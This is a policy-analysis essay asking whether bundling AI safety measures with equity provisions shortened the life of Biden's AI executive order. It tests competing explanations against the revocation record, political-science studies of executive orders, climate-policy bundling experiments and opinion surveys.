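If the president dislikes the safety measures enough to revoke them on their own, the equity provisions make no difference, as the compulsion explanation implies. Even mild dislike is enough if revoking an order has almost no downside for the president. But if the president likes the safety measures and wants to keep them, a separate safety order would survive, while one that also contained equity provisions might still be revoked.

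The model treats Republicans' dislike of the equity provisions and their dislike of the safety measures as independent, but they may not have been. The equity provisions could have made Republicans dislike the safety measures by association, which would raise s. This partisan coding could have hurt safety measures even in documents that never mentioned discrimination.

The four explanations lead to different expectations about Trump's first-day list of revocations and about what followed:

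| Explanation | First-day list | Biden's separate documents | Rewriting in 2025 | Return of testing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundling | Includes the AI order because of its equity provisions | Security measures without equity provisions survive | Officials cut equity and keep safety, including reporting | Safety measures return without equity |
| Compulsion | Includes the AI order because of its duties on developers | Documents survive if they put no new duties on American AI companies | Voluntary testing stays and compulsory reporting goes | Testing returns only in voluntary form |
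| Routine | Includes well-known orders on any subject | Less famous documents survive | Officials keep useful work under new names | The new president issues similar policies as his own |
| Legal form | Could include any order | Statutes and final rules outlast orders and proposals | Unfinished measures lapse | Anything that returns by order is just as exposed |

### Checking the explanations against the record

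The list of Biden actions that Trump revoked on his first day gives only weak support to the claim that combining safety with equity shortened the order's life. Trump's complaint about diversity programs fits the claim, and the same list cancelled Biden's order on racial equity. But many of the 78 items had nothing to do with equity, such as the instructions on who would run a department if its leaders left. Adding an item took almost no effort, so Trump would have needed a reason to leave out a separate safety order, especially one that made companies report to the government.

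The closest thing Biden had to a separate safety document was the national security memorandum of October 2024, which Trump put under review instead of revoking on his first day. This slightly supports the claim that combining safety with equity provisions shortened the order's life, but Trump treated all of Biden's national security memoranda that way. The testing in the memorandum was also voluntary, so its treatment fits equally well with the explanation that the order was repealed because it imposed requirements on companies.

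The best test in the record is the proposed reporting rule, and it counts against the claim that equity provisions shortened the order's life. The rule was a separate document that contained nothing on discrimination and relied on powers that Trump left in place. After he revoked the Biden order, the Commerce Department could have finished the rule without reviving any equity provision, but it let the proposal lapse. The department also stopped enforcing Biden's chip diffusion rule, another security measure without equity provisions that burdened American companies.

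Officials may have dropped the reporting rule partly because of its association with Biden, as a defender of the bundling claim could argue. But the administration kept AISI, the restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and much of Biden's policy on government AI, so that association alone was not enough to end a measure.

When officials rewrote the policy in 2025, they removed equity language but kept security tests, which partly supports the claim that combining safety with equity provisions shortened the order's life. But many safeguards from the AI Bill of Rights also survived, and compulsory reporting did not. Opposition to compulsory rules better explains the loss of reporting. It explains less well why officials removed bias tests for government AI, where dislike of equity policy is the obvious reason.

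In June 2026 Trump brought back pre-release review without any equity provisions, which fits the claim that bundling safety with equity shortened the Biden order's life. The timing fits less well, because officials could have restored the order's safety measures at any point in the more than 16 months after its repeal, but acted only after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A visible danger seems to have changed their view of testing more than the absence of equity provisions did.

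Events in 2026 also count against the compulsion explanation. The administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and Hegseth had earlier threatened the company with the Defense Production Act. These officials clearly had no general objection to compelling an AI company. They may have objected to a permanent duty on every developer, or only to the one Biden had created. Some critics from 2024 were more consistent, such as Adam Thierer, who criticized both the Biden order and Trump's handling of new models.

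The explanation based on legal form passes most of these tests, partly because it involves so few predictions. It accounts for the different outcomes of the investment restrictions, which had a final rule and later a statute, and the reporting requirement, which was only proposed. But a final rule protects a policy less when officials can decline to enforce it. The chip diffusion rule was also final, yet it had no practical effect from May 2025, 18 months before its formal repeal.

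### Which executive orders do presidents revoke?

Political scientists have studied thousands of executive orders to find out why some last longer than others. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined all orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis to estimate the risk that an order still in force would end in a given year, and how that risk varied with the order's features and the political situation.

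Thrower expected an order's life to depend partly on the order itself and partly on the politics it later faced, and the data supported her theory. Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of unsigned study notes, gives these estimates from the article:

- Orders from periods of divided government, when the president's party did not control Congress, had a 20 percent lower risk of revocation.
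- Orders based on a recent statute had a 30 percent lower risk.
- Foreign policy orders had a 24 percent lower risk than domestic ones.

The notes are not a reliable substitute for the article, and they contradict themselves about the effect of a president's popularity, so the figures are best read as approximate. For example, an order with a 5 percent risk of revocation each year would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. If the risk were 20 percent lower, or 4 percent a year, that chance would rise to about 66 percent. A difference of this size matters across thousands of orders but cannot determine whether a particular order survives.

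On these measures, the Biden order had mixed prospects. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, which might suggest a lower risk of repeal. But it was a domestic order, and its reporting duty relied on a law from 1950 rather than a recent statute, which would have shown that Congress at the time supported the duty.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended it to January 2021. They found that 74 percent of non-ceremonial orders had never been revoked. The average chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was 11 percent. A successor from the opposing party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points, and unified control of the government at the time of signing raised it by about 3 points.

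These numbers count against the simplest version of the routine explanation. A change of party makes revocation more likely, but most orders survive one. Presidents revoked more orders from their own party than from the other, and about 29 percent of the revoked orders were ones they had signed themselves. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) similarly reports that the average number of reversals per year did not differ much after a change of party.

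But the averages include many minor orders, and a new president is more likely to notice a famous one. Trump also revoked far more in 2025 than presidents usually do. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript that builds on Thrower's work, he revoked eleven of Obama's orders on taking office in 2017, while Obama had revoked nine of George W. Bush's in 2009 and Bush 25 of Clinton's in 2001. Trump's first-day order of 2025 revoked 78 items. These included memoranda as well as executive orders, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is large. The routine explanation therefore fits Trump in 2025 better than it fits presidents in general.

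Mass revocations also give little evidence of what a president thinks of each order. In a supplement to their paper, Lowande and Poznansky point out that a single order by Ronald Reagan in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House called those orders obsolete or inactive. Reagan changed little by revoking them, but he got news coverage for his campaign against regulation.

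The same supplement gives reasons to be careful with all the estimates. The two researchers found that the original data omitted 20 revocations and listed the wrong revoking president for 65 orders. When they added or removed control variables, most of the main effects changed size, and some changed direction. Disagreement between the old president and the new one was the most consistent predictor.

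*Between Two Fires* covers 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013, of which presidents revoked 972, or about a third. Longer orders and orders that had attracted public attention were more likely to be changed or revoked, which gives the bundling claim some support. The Biden order was very long because it covered so many subjects, and a separate safety order would have been much shorter. But long orders also tend to do more, so length may only be a sign of importance.

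The other finding is that fewer than 1 percent of amendments between 1949 and 2013 changed an order so much that they essentially rewrote it. Officials who amend an order heavily have to draft new text and get agencies to agree, whereas revoking the whole order takes a single decision. A president who liked section 4 of the Biden order and disliked the rest would therefore have had a practical reason to revoke all of it. With two separate orders, the president could have kept one and revoked the other with no extra work.

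This is probably the best argument for the bundling claim, because it doesn't assume any hostility to the safety measures. It would be more convincing if Trump had reissued the parts he liked. He had time to amend Biden's cybersecurity order in June 2025, and he kept some of it. But he did not restore the reporting duty in any form.

Lowande and Poznansky also help explain why testing outlasted the order. They distinguish a policy from its results, such as land sold or staff reassigned. A later president can cancel the policy but may be unable to undo its results easily. Presidents revoked 21 percent of orders that directly produced such results, compared with 30 percent of the others. The Biden order mostly asked for reports, guidance and rules, which are easy to abandon. By January 2025, however, AISI employed trained staff and had test methods and agreements with two leading developers.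 Closing it would have meant losing abilities that the new administration soon found useful.

None of these studies records whether an order combined unrelated purposes. Thrower wrote in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, that her article dealt with outside constraints on presidents. She called for research on how an order's drafting affects how long it lasts.

### Coalitions and vote trading

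Politicians often combine measures because neither can pass alone. Political scientists call this vote trading, or logrolling. For example, take a legislature with three groups of equal size and two proposals, with these gains and losses:

| | Safety measure | Equity measure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +3 | –1 | +2 |
| Group B | –1 | +3 | +2 |
| Group C | –1 | –1 | –2 |

If the legislature votes on the two measures separately, each fails by two groups to one. If it votes on them together, groups A and B both gain, and the package passes. Group C cannot later repeal the law without winning over A or B, the groups that passed it.

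An executive order lacks this protection because presidents can issue and revoke orders without any votes. Combining the provisions also doubles group C's loss, which gives a president from that group more reason to revoke the order. If the burden of revoking an order is 1.5 on the same scale, that president will leave a separate safety order alone but revoke the combined one. In theory, then, bundling is more useful in a statute than in an executive order.

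Combining safety with equity provisions gave unions and civil rights groups a reason to support the order. Their support might have protected it if they had been strong enough to make revocation politically damaging. *Persistent unilateral action*, a paper that formally models this process, attributes the survival of presidents' actions to the power of interest groups. In the model, an order can lead to changes that strengthen the people it helps and soften opposition to it. The Biden order lasted less than 15 months, which gave its beneficiaries little time to gain strength. Most of them were also Democratic allies, whose objections would have done Trump little political harm.

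The equity provisions mainly rewarded people who already supported Biden. A better trade would have given Republicans something they wanted. In the 2026 Senate talks, negotiators tried to do this by combining safety rules with preemption of state laws, which many Republicans favored. That offer lost Democratic votes, so such a trade would not have guaranteed success.

### Evidence from climate policy

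The closest experiments on bundling are about climate change. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested 40 climate, social and economic policies on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. It used two conjoint experiments, in which researchers randomly vary the parts of a package and ask people to judge the result. With enough answers, they can estimate how much each part raises or lowers support for the whole.

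Support for climate policy rose, especially among people of color, when the package included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, a summary for campaigners, reports that including a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionized clean energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points.

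A later experiment had a less encouraging result. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, surveyed 2,521 American adults in 2021, half of them liberal and half conservative. Some rated four climate policies, such as a carbon tax, on their own. Others rated the same policies together with an addition. The scale ran from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

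| Addition to the climate policy | Change in average support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social justice measures | –0.05 | Conservatives' support fell, and liberals' did not rise significantly |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | No significant change on either side |
| Infrastructure | –0.01 | No significant change on either side |
| A pause in new environmental regulations | –0.08 | Liberals' support fell, and conservatives' did not rise significantly |

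In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, attributed the drop in popularity to negativity bias. People oppose policies they dislike more strongly than they support policies they like, so adding a policy to a package can drive away more people than it attracts.

The two studies may be compatible. According to Marshall and colleagues, Democrats' support in 2020 rose with the economic additions, while Republicans' stayed the same. Their own test of redistribution showed a similar pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. The type of addition probably matters more than the number of subjects in a package.

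The social justice measures in the 2024 study resemble the Biden order more closely than a minimum wage does, because they included a commission to monitor how policies affect marginalized communities, similar to the order's civil rights reviews. The experiment therefore gives the bundling claim some support, since adding equity measures reduced conservative backing for the package and brought no significant gain in return.

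There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this result to the AI order. The average loss was small, about a seventh of the distance between "slightly oppose" and "slightly support". Climate policy already divided the parties in 2021, while AI policy was less familiar. The researchers also measured what people thought of a proposal, whereas the fate of the Biden order depended on one president and his advisers. Few voters would have known that the order included a reporting duty.

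Marshall and colleagues also left out the names of parties and politicians so that people would react to the content. But everyone who saw the real AI order knew it came from Biden. In *Whose policy is it anyway?*, Diamond and Zhao (2021) gave 2,145 people arguments for a combined clean energy policy, varying both the argument and the group that made it. Some arguments and groups were persuasive across party lines. A similar result for AI would suggest that Biden's name was a bigger obstacle than the equity provisions.

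*Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* describes another line of research, on packages that combine a costly measure with compensation for the people who bear the cost. Such packages can increase support across ideological groups. The Biden order offered small AI firms some help through research computing and measures to promote competition, but its equity provisions did not compensate the companies or conservatives who objected to the reporting requirements.

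Researchers could test this directly for AI policy with a simple experiment. They could show people the reporting duty alone or with equity provisions, and attribute it to Biden, Trump or nobody. This would separate the effect of the contents from the effect of the sponsor. Congressional staff or party officials would be a more useful sample than voters, since few voters follow the subject.

### What officials and the public thought about AI rules

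The parties already differed over AI regulation before Biden signed the order. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships twice before the order. The spring 2022 round, held before the release of ChatGPT, had 524 responses, and the spring 2023 round had 504.

| Officials who thought the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
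|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Difference | 32 points | 16 points |

The order cannot have caused a partisan gap that already existed in 2022. Republicans probably started out more doubtful about AI rules because they are more doubtful about regulation in general. Hatz and colleagues found that officials from the two parties had similar expectations of AI's effects and disagreed mainly about what the government should do. This fits the compulsion explanation, since an order without equity provisions would still have been regulation.

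But the gap halved in a year, and by mid-2023 about two-thirds of local Republican officials supported regulation. So existing attitudes don't fully explain Republican opposition to the order. Something else, such as the order itself, the election campaign or lobbying by technology investors, made national Republicans more hostile even though local ones had been moving toward support. The survey cannot show which, because it ended before any of these could have had much effect. Local officials may also be more practical than members of Congress, who have more to gain from national party conflict.

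In the survey's two rounds combined, 52 percent of officials supported auditing AI hiring systems for bias, and 72 percent supported rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". Democrats were more supportive of both. A large majority supported the rules even though they combined safety with fairness, but because the survey asked about the two together, it doesn't show whether Republicans objected to one more than the other.

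In March 2024, three months after Trump promised to cancel the order, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans how important various features were when they chose an AI service (*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). On a scale from 1 to 7, measures against dangerous or harmful content averaged 5.65 and efforts to reduce bias, a separate item, averaged 5.54. Democratic Party supporters rated both higher than other respondents did.

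The public evidently did not see safety and fairness as opposing goals. The party difference on safety suggests that removing the equity provisions would not have made AI safety nonpartisan. But respondents were judging products rather than laws, and "safety" in the question covered all kinds of illegal or harmful content. Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may not want its developer to report to the Commerce Department.

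Neither survey asked about the Biden order, and neither tested whether people would have liked its safety measures more without the rest.

### Arguments for separate and combined measures

Several people argued for separating safety from equity, though for different reasons. Neil Chilson suggested an order focused on the government's own misuse of AI. The America First Policy Institute later wanted federal rules to treat transparency and child safety differently from rules against algorithmic discrimination. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act of 2026 for being "targeted".

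Chilson's argument does not suggest that the safety measures would have lasted longer on their own, because he objected to them most. The institute's position better supports the claim that bundling shortened the order's life, since it suggests that some of Trump's allies would have accepted disclosure rules from a document without equity provisions. But the institute took this position in a debate about replacing state laws with federal rules, which would have freed companies from laws they disliked more. In 2023, a federal reporting duty would only have added to companies' obligations.

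Bills that separated safety from equity had mixed results with Republicans. The 2024 bill to make AISI permanent had four Republican sponsors, and Hawley sponsored a much stricter testing bill in 2025. Neither bill reached a floor vote. Cruz opposed the AISI bill although it was voluntary and had no civil rights agenda, and his successful amendment against "equitable" AI targeted Biden's wider policy. The amendment is evidence that the two subjects remained politically linked even when a bill covered only safety. It also shows a possible bargain, since the committee then approved the institute.

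Arati Prabhakar, Kamala Harris and Nicol Turner Lee, by contrast, defended a broad approach. Their argument is mainly about what a government owes its citizens, so a shorter life for the order would not refute it. A president could reasonably accept more political risk to address harms that AI was already causing. The bundling claim concerns only whether the safety measures suffered as a result.

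Supporters of a broad order can also argue that one confined to frontier models would have had too few backers. This worry seems to apply less to testing, since OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the AISI bill, which had no equity provisions. When Trump's officials kept the institute in 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation credited industry and lawmakers of both parties. The equity provisions had attracted other groups.

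Compulsory reporting had fewer defenders. Companies had little reason to defend a requirement that applied to them, and civil rights groups had asked for other things. A separate order might have made this lack of support more obvious. But the broad coalition did not save the requirement either, and its members had their own provisions to defend in January 2025.

Prabhakar also argued that both subjects needed better ways to test AI. She was partly right, since CAISI later examined DeepSeek's models for both security flaws and political content. But the problems that testing finds need different remedies. An agency can correct a biased benefits program by reviewing decisions and hearing appeals, while a model that helps people make weapons may have to stay unreleased.
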